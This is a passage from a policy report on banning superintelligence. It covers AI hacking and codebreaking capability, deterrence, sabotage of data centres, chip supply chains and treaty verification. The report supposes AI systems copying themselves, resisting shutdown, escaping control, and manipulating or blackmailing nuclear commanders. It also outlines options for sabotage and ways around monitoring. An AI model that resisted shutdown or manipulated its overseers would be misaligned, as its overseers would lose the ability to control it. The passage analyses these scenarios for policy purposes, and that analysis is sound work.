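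It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their average for 2025. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

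American officials took Mythos seriously. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and interception agency, as saying that the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti is campaigning for a ban and does not describe the conditions of the test, so the remark is hard to weigh. The government's actions are better evidence. When Anthropic released a restricted version to the public, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for a time. Governments usually apply such controls to arms and the technology for making them.

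Mythos Preview showed a different skill in July 2026 with its attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halved the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

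Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions remained impractical to attack. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, according to The Hacker News (2026). The discovery helped defenders because Anthropic disclosed it. An intelligence agency that found a similar flaw in a scheme already in use would gain more by keeping it secret, and could easily afford $100,000.

By December this was less hypothetical. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA that they might plausibly break current encryption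 with enough computing. The administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement mentions tighter security and restricted access but no pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has disputed the reports of a request.

If officials did make the request, it offers supporters of a ban some encouragement, because a security agency was willing to ask for restraint. But VandeHei says the officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results, which is what one would expect of officials who thought the work had high military value. A pause at private companies would also leave the NSA free to do its own research. VandeHei adds that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. One of the agencies with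 the most to gain from a codebreaking model is therefore among the first to see it.

An advantage in codebreaking may not last, because the other side can change its codes. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will take longer, and a spy who has stored their old messages could still read them.

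### Doubts about a "wonder weapon"

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that an AI model that is superb at breaking into computer systems may still be unable to win a war against a nuclear power. He applies this to superintelligence as well as lesser systems. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by far richer countries. Fearon thinks AI would not change this, because a state needs to get only a few warheads through to destroy an attacker's cities.

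To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once. An enormous number of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without enough information about the toss. If missile defence became perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Even brilliantly designed new weapons would take time to deploy, because they would need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

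Fearon is persuasive about conquest, but a state could still gain much militarily from subnuclear dominance without invading a nuclear power. He also admits that he has no answer if an AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who command nuclear weapons. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government could race for a wonder weapon that was never possible, much as Britain built bombers in the 1930s partly because it believed exaggerated claims about their effect on morale.

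Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, also doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons. She regards advanced AI as an information technology, which has military effects only when someone connects it to weapons or infrastructure. She concludes that this makes a ban harder, even though states give up weapons of lower value more readily. States have made binding treaties about things that explode, poison or infect, but they have only voluntary norms on cyberattacks and no agreement on industrial automation, despite its many military uses. The harm from an information technology is diffuse and hard to see, so leaders feel little urgency about controlling it. If she is right, doubts that AI would be a decisive weapon would remove one obstacle to a ban, but also one of the main reasons for wanting it.

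### A system that nobody controls

Campaigners for a ban mostly accept that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but deny that the state that built it would control that power. Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (RUSI, 2026). He expects a superintelligent system to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. He argues that building one would hand control of the most powerful weapon in history to the weapon itself. Since no state has an interest in that, he concludes, all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

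Miotti makes the same point in economic terms. A principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates a task to an agent who has different aims and cannot be fully supervised, as every general does with subordinates. Miotti calls superintelligence the ultimate case, because the agent would be far more capable than its principal and nobody knows how to make it obey. On this view, superintelligence has negative military value, and a state that gave it up would lose nothing.

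If governments accepted that a superintelligence would destroy its owner, they would no longer see high military value in it, which is the main obstacle to most bans. A ban would then be closer to a safety rule, and a government would want to keep to it even if a rival cheated, because building its own system would only add a second danger.

Whether fear of losing control outweighs military value depends on how likely governments think that loss is. Browne and Miotti treat it as almost certain, and some prominent scientists agree with them that no method of control is in sight. Others, including many of the people building the systems, think control is difficult but achievable. An official who hears both sides will probably settle on a probability in between. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a race would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative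 was to fall behind. They contrast this with the first nuclear test in 1945, which some scientists had feared would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

There is only modest historical evidence that a shared danger leads states to restrain themselves. Nixon's officials doubted in 1969 that anyone could control an epidemic, but the Soviet Union went on to prepare smallpox as a weapon. The United States could also fall back on nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, whereas a state that believed it could control superintelligence would have no similar substitute.

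The other weakness concerns systems that fall just short of superintelligence. Mythos Preview can break into networks and find flaws in codes, and as far as anyone has shown, people can direct it to do so. Armed forces will want its successors. Each success is evidence that such systems are useful and mostly controllable, but little evidence about the point at which control might fail. If a ban sets the limit close to superintelligence, armies can keep the useful systems, as they kept dazzlers when they gave up blinding lasers. But states will then build systems as close as they can to a limit that nobody can locate clearly. If drafters set the limit far lower for safety, as MIRI's researchers do, the ban also takes away systems that are valuable and apparently under control, so the argument that uncontrollable systems have no military value does not apply to them.

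### When building looks better than abstaining

A simple calculation shows how much depends on a government's confidence. Suppose it must choose between building superintelligence and abstaining. If anyone builds the system, the builder keeps control of it with probability p. The outcomes have these invented values for the government that is choosing:

- it builds the system and keeps control: 10
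- a rival builds the system and keeps control: −50
- whoever builds the system loses control: −100
- nobody builds it: 0

If the government abstains, the rival builds with probability q. The expected value of building is

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100,

and the expected value of abstaining is

q × [−50p − 100(1 − p)] = −q × (100 − 50p).

| Chance of keeping control (p) | Value of building | Value of abstaining | Building is better if |
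|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −45 | −75q | q is above 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −12 | −60q | q is above 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | −52.5q | always |

If a government has a 50 per cent chance of keeping control, building is a very bad choice, and it should build only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to build anyway. At 80 per cent, building is still worse than a world in which nobody builds, but it becomes the better choice if the government sees a one-in-five chance that the rival will build. Two governments in this position could both build a system that each wished nobody had. Above about 91 per cent, the government builds even if it is certain that the rival will not.

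In this calculation, warnings about losing control lower p and a treaty lowers q. The treaty has to lower q a long way to change the decision of a government that is fairly confident of staying in control, so the means of detecting a rival's programme are as important as the wording of the ban.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would defect if it understood the odds. It accepts that a reckless state might gamble on a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power against a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but says the real odds are nothing like that. The calculation agrees that building is never the better choice if p, the chance of keeping control, is zero. But a government would have to be almost certain of losing control to rule out building whatever its rival did. If it saw even a 10 per cent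 chance of keeping control, it would do better to build if it was more than about 94 per cent sure that its rival would.

The results are sensitive to the invented values. If losing control counts as −1,000, because it means the end of everyone, a government that is 95 per cent confident should build only if q is above about 0.42, rather than in every case. If Fearon is right that a rival's system could not overcome a nuclear deterrent, the −50 might be only −10, and at p = 0.8 the threshold for q rises from 0.2 to about 0.43. His scepticism therefore supports restraint in this respect. But it may also weaken the campaigners' own argument, because a system that could not outwit a nuclear-armed state's defences might also be less able to destroy humanity.

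The calculation gives both states the same p, although each government is likely to trust its own engineers more than its rival's. It assumes that a state which builds the system does so first and ends the contest. It also assumes that q stays the same whatever the government does, but a race makes the rival hurry, which would probably lower p for both. It has only one round, so neither side can retaliate or rebuild trust. It treats the government as a single decision-maker that weighs all outcomes dispassionately, and it ignores companies, which may build the system whatever their governments prefer. Nobody knows p, and no experiment short of building the system would settle it.

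### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals already restrain one another without a treaty. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state seeks dominance through AI, its rivals face disaster whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin. The threat works even on governments that trust their engineers to keep control of the system, which is an advantage over the argument from uncontrollability.

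The rivals would have a ladder of options, from the least to the most violent:

- spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them
- missile or bomb attacks on the same targets
- attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI

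Data centres would be hard to defend because they are large and stand above ground. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also recruit insiders or strike during construction. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what they would attack and why, to build data centres away from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. The last follows the ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable.

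The claim that this system already exists is the least convincing part. Their own paper says that several corporate projects to build superintelligence are under way, yet no government is publicly known to have sabotaged one, and no developer is publicly known to have slowed down for fear of sabotage. They could answer that no project has come close enough to provoke an attack. That may be true, but it would mean the threat is still a prediction about how governments would behave later and does not yet restrain developers.

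Their nuclear examples also count against their argument. They mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. States have used sabotage and bombing against weaker countries. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States have sabotaged and bombed Iran's nuclear programme. Attacking a nuclear-armed great power would be much more dangerous.

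Critics in the collection by Kreps and colleagues raise further problems. Mueller notes that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack, a sabotage operation or an assassination, so it is hard to deter such attacks by threatening revenge. That helps the saboteur, but the victim might also blame the wrong country. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Fearon denies that the military advantage would be large enough to justify a pre-emptive attack. Leaders who agreed with him would not carry out a threat to attack, so the threat would deter nobody.

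There is also no clear moment to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI developers improve their models step by step, and the model that helps with medical research this year may be an early version of the one a rival fears. A government that attacked early would be bombing a civilian business, but if it waited for proof, it might be too late.

Sabotage and a ban are more alike than their supporters suggest, because both depend on a great power's willingness to attack another great power's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a treaty without the threat of force would fail, and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that enforcing a treaty might require military action, and cites the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Under a treaty, states at least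 agree on which activities would justify an attack, and have a way to show that they are not carrying them out.

### Stigma and public opinion

Stigma might restrain a government that thinks the risk of building superintelligence is worth taking, as it helped to restrain governments that still thought poison gas useful. There are signs of widespread disapproval of superintelligence, but few signs yet of a stigma as strong as the one against gas.

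The disapproval crosses political lines. Browne counts more than 800 prominent people among the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Besides Bannon and Mullen, they include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Miotti reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Former defence ministers and military chiefs rarely join such a campaign before anyone has used the weapon. But most of these people are retired or out of power, and the British government has declined to support a ban.

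Opinion polls provide similar evidence. In a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, the survey is more than a year old, and most respondents had probably thought little about the subject. The 64 per cent also includes both people who want to wait and people who want to stop for good. The survey covers only Americans, and a ban would also need the consent of China's government, which does not have to win elections.

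Campaigners against superintelligence have no victims to show the public. Campaigners against blinding lasers had none either, but they could liken the lasers to gas. Campaigners against superintelligence compare it with nuclear war, as Browne does, but the comparison is weaker because people have to imagine both the machine and the way it would kill them. If the campaigners are right about the danger, they also cannot count on an early disaster to persuade people, because the first one might kill everyone. A smaller accident with a less capable system might change opinion, though developers could blame it on poor engineering and promise to do better.

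The technology is also popular. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for work, study and company, while the public had no everyday use for mustard gas. For a stigma against superintelligence to form, people would have to distinguish it from products that the same companies make in the same data centres with much the same methods. That is possible in principle, since most people accept nuclear power stations and medical research on germs while condemning nuclear and biological weapons. But those weapons looked and worked differently from the civilian products, whereas superintelligence might reach the public as a better version of an assistant they already liked.

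Some developers advertise superintelligence as their goal. That does not rule out a ban, because manufacturers were still promoting blinding lasers the year states prohibited them. But those manufacturers had few customers and no part in their countries' economic plans, whereas leading AI companies have many customers, and the US and Chinese governments regard the industry as a source of national strength.

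A ban on superintelligence might deepen the stigma, as the landmine treaty probably did, but its supporters cannot count on that effect to help get it signed. For now, disapproval probably makes it easier for a politician to propose restraint, but it does not yet seriously harm a government that builds the system. A government that thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of staying in control would need a much stronger reason to hold back.

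## Superintelligence: who must agree and how compliance could be checked

A government that is fairly confident of controlling a superintelligence will hold back only if it is nearly sure that its rivals are holding back too. How sure it can be depends on how many rivals could build one and how closely it can watch them. Only a few companies make the chips used to train the most advanced AI, which helps limit the number of capable rivals and makes them easier to watch. But the methods for checking how those chips are used are mostly unfinished.

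### Who could build it

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the possessors are the states that could build one soon. In late 2026 there seem to be two, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many researchers work on the most advanced models covered eight developers, five of them American (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI) and three Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). Two states is fewer than the five naval powers that had to agree in 1922, but each government would have to restrain several companies.

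Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind American ones. He said Chinese developers were short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

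Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The two countries could therefore begin a deal on their own, but it could not last long unless the others joined.

Published models make it easier for others to catch up. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. No treaty could recall weights that have already been released, and the MIRI draft agreement is meant only to prevent large-scale further training.

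Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also helps followers. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says that DeepSeek almost certainly used Western models in this way to train R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million. A ban that stopped the leaders would leave developers that rely on distillation with no new models to copy. But existing models are stronger than most that a developer could train from scratch within the draft's limits. Distilling them could produce a better model without breaking the limits, unless inspectors noticed those models' outputs in the training data.

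### The chip supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the bottleneck is in manufacturing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that about three factories make all the processors.

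To control the supply of new chips, the United States and China would therefore mainly need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Including Taiwan would be awkward because China claims it and most states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

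The concentration will not last for ever, and China already makes some notable AI chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could achieve the longer period. They acknowledge that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this figure, so it is best to treat the figure as a rough guide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that building monitoring into chips would take 18 months to four years of development, then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The chokepoints may have weakened by the end of that period, which totals five and a half to eight years.

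There is even less time because the amount of computing a project needs keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 370 in three years. Many more states and companies could obtain and hide 370 chips.

### Declaring and tracking chips

The draft agreement would first give each party 120 days to register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, with serial numbers where it had them. Each party would also have to move those chips into declared facilities. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would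 have to stop making them.

No such register exists, but inspectors could build one from sales records and use those records to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Governments should do better because they can compel companies to answer, whereas Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites.

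Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill ten data centres of 10,000 chips each. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose value if inspectors could keep new chips out of it.

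### Finding hidden data centres

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a city. Satellites can detect the data centre's substations, power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite surveillance reliably finds sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

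Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows. They also estimate how quickly governments could find and register those clusters.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach the limit | Difficulty of finding it | Time to register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | 1 day |
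| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | 10 days |
| 100 | 117 days | Starting to be difficult | 100 days |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still | 2 years |

The clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most worrying because they could break the rule in under two weeks and satellites might not find them. The draft's limit provides some protection, since its drafters set it well below the level where they expect danger. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years, though that margin shrinks as training methods improve.

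Electricity records can help find smaller sites, but they do not show what the electricity is for. Ansari notes that a climate simulation can look much like AI training, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious buildings, which should settle the matter quickly because racks of servers and their cooling systems are hard to mistake for anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification do. They also find that existing proposals give this search less attention than they give chips already under monitoring.

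### Checking what the chips do

Under the draft, inspectors would have continuous access to declared data centres and could install cameras and meters to check that nobody was training large new models. Operators would declare the work their chips do and save intermediate results from it. Inspectors could then test the declarations by repeating a few pieces of the work on other computers and checking whether the results match.

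Power meters help catch work the operator has not declared. If their readings suggest that the chips did 100 units of computing and the declared jobs account for 70, the operator has to explain the other 30.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips could also make training impractical. During training, the groups must constantly exchange large updates, whereas answering users' questions requires much less traffic between them. Slowing connections would work less well if researchers learned to train models across poorly connected chips, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

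These methods are at very different stages of development. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when data centres cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No one has built a working prototype of a chip with a built-in meter that resists tampering. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record its operations, but the company designed them for debugging, so a determined owner could probably falsify them. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature.

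Researchers have begun to test some of the others. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training and other work, including training hidden within a declared service. This is a useful start, but testing one chip in a laboratory is very different from checking a large data centre whose owner wants to deceive inspectors.

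If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this rule reliable enough to solve the problem of monitored chips today. They may be right technically, but they leave law, commerce and sovereignty out of their analysis. A government whose economy and armed forces depended on the chips would be very reluctant to shut them down whenever a foreign inspector had doubts.

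Checking that existing models are not helping to develop better ones is harder than checking for new training runs. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for such help to matter much. That is now harder to assume. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing "automated AI development". Amodo makes verification hardware, so it benefits from such requests. If models can do AI research, inspectors will also need to monitor what people ask permitted models to do, which is far more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

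### Spies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use instruments or features of the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three need little new technology and could expose hidden chips, false declarations or secret research.

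Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Their draft agreement would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work. Parties would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. In the 1990s, an international centre helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills.

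Baker and colleagues warn that detecting a violation depends on how many people take part in it and how loyal they are. Even the vast Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a senior scientist defected. A secret AI project might need far fewer staff. A handful of researchers with ordinary computers could look for a better training method. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

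The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, which is much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, these inspections would be much easier to block than under that convention. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

The most important inspections are therefore the easiest to block. The drafters could answer that a veto would arouse suspicion and that each power would have its own intelligence. But American officials wrongly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of hidden weapons.

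### Inspecting military data centres

The trade-off between transparency and security is severe for data centres because commercial, military and intelligence work can share the same buildings and even the same chips. An inspector might see which customers an operator serves or what data an intelligence agency analyses. Models pose a particular risk because a copied model is ready to use, whereas a state that learns how a missile works must still build one.

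States therefore have the most to lose from inspection at the sites where a secret military project would be most dangerous. The draft covers any sufficiently powerful cluster, even if the armed forces use it for something unrelated to AI. But Ansari considers many of the automated checks it would use at sensitive sites immature.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is probably true, but military officials are likely to resist such access more than any other measure. Inspectors could instead stay outside and measure power and network traffic, much as American inspectors waited at the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Scher and colleagues expect such measurements to provide only some clues.

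The draft's rules on sharing information make the trade-off worse. Inspectors would have to protect secrets and report only what was relevant to the agreement, but the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman found that rivals could always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming. The draft's arrangement would reveal much more than that.

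Each power would also learn from the register where the other's clusters are. The largest are visible anyway, but a small military cluster might be secret until its owner declared it. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips into known facilities, because other states could disable them more easily if a party broke the agreement. Generals would probably oppose signing for the same reason.

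### Proof without disclosure

Better technology could ease the trade-off by confirming that a data centre complied without revealing its models or data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes to install special hardware in data centres and to build a separate data centre that both sides have verified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

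1. A device on the data centre's network computes a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
2. The operator declares what the chips did and sends the underlying data to computers that both sides guard.
3. Those computers check the data against the fingerprints and rerun a sample of the work.
4. They report only whether the work complied, then erase the data.

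This would do for software what information barriers do for nuclear warheads. But both sides must trust the equipment, and a manufacturer could build in a hidden way to leak data or report false results. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. Ansari suggests a realistic standard, modelled on the IAEA's work, in which tampering would leave evidence even if nobody could prevent it.

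Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but concluded that states could probably get round the technical methods until research advanced substantially. The recording device is still only a schematic design. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, verification of data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. If governments signed a ban soon, they would have to rely mainly on inspections, spying and keeping chips switched off.

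### Counting chips or judging models

Dodge and Hochberg argue that "count-and-cap" arms control suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology such as AI. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inventory would not show which. They say the things that matter are computing time, model weights, talent and electricity, none of which an inspector can usefully count or cap. They also expect China to cheat while American courts and officials make the United States comply.

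*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares inspecting AI models with inspecting missiles. Inspectors could tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, and experts could agree on what the reading meant. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will do harm.

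Supporters of a ban can reply that checking compliance would mean counting chips and the operations they perform, not judging what a model might do. Chips are physical, expensive and easy to recognise by their memory and processors. Dodge and Hochberg also rely on these properties, since they want the United States to deny China advanced hardware, including chips already in circulation. Their evidence of smuggling counts against export controls as much as against a treaty.

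The reply also weakens Vaynman and Volpe's prediction that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expected military and civilian AI to differ only in the code, but a large AI data centre is recognisable from space. However, counting chips shows only how much computing a state could do. Unlike battleships, whose purpose was obvious, chips can be used either to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and finding out which requires the intrusive checks that rivals are most likely to refuse.

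The argument that China would cheat is one-sided, because the United States could cheat too, as the CIA's hidden stock of toxins showed. But an American violation would probably be more likely to leak than a Chinese one, so China would have some advantage in secrecy. Mistrust already affects much less ambitious talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of a summit with the United States, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

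### States outside the agreement

The draft gives governments a strong incentive to join. Parties could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing from a party, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could cut off this access too. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to disable or hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving.

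If a state inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the parties would normally begin with sanctions, travel bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

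These rules are clearer than an unwritten threat of sabotage, but the state under attack might not have joined the treaty, in which case it would not be bound by them. A nuclear-armed government would be unlikely to care that the coalition attacking its data centres considered the attack lawful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but governments have long disagreed about whether that right allows them to strike before an attack is imminent.

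The attacking state would also judge the evidence, and the Executive Council would review the case only afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but by then Iraq no longer had the weapons inspectors were looking for. A hidden data centre would be easier to confirm than a hidden germ laboratory, but the attacker might still be wrong about what the chips there were doing.

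The threat of force is most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build superintelligence. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to either accept the violation or attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which each country installs switches that can permanently shut down the other's chips. That would avoid bombing, but each government would have to let its main rival shut down computers that its economy and armed forces increasingly depend on.
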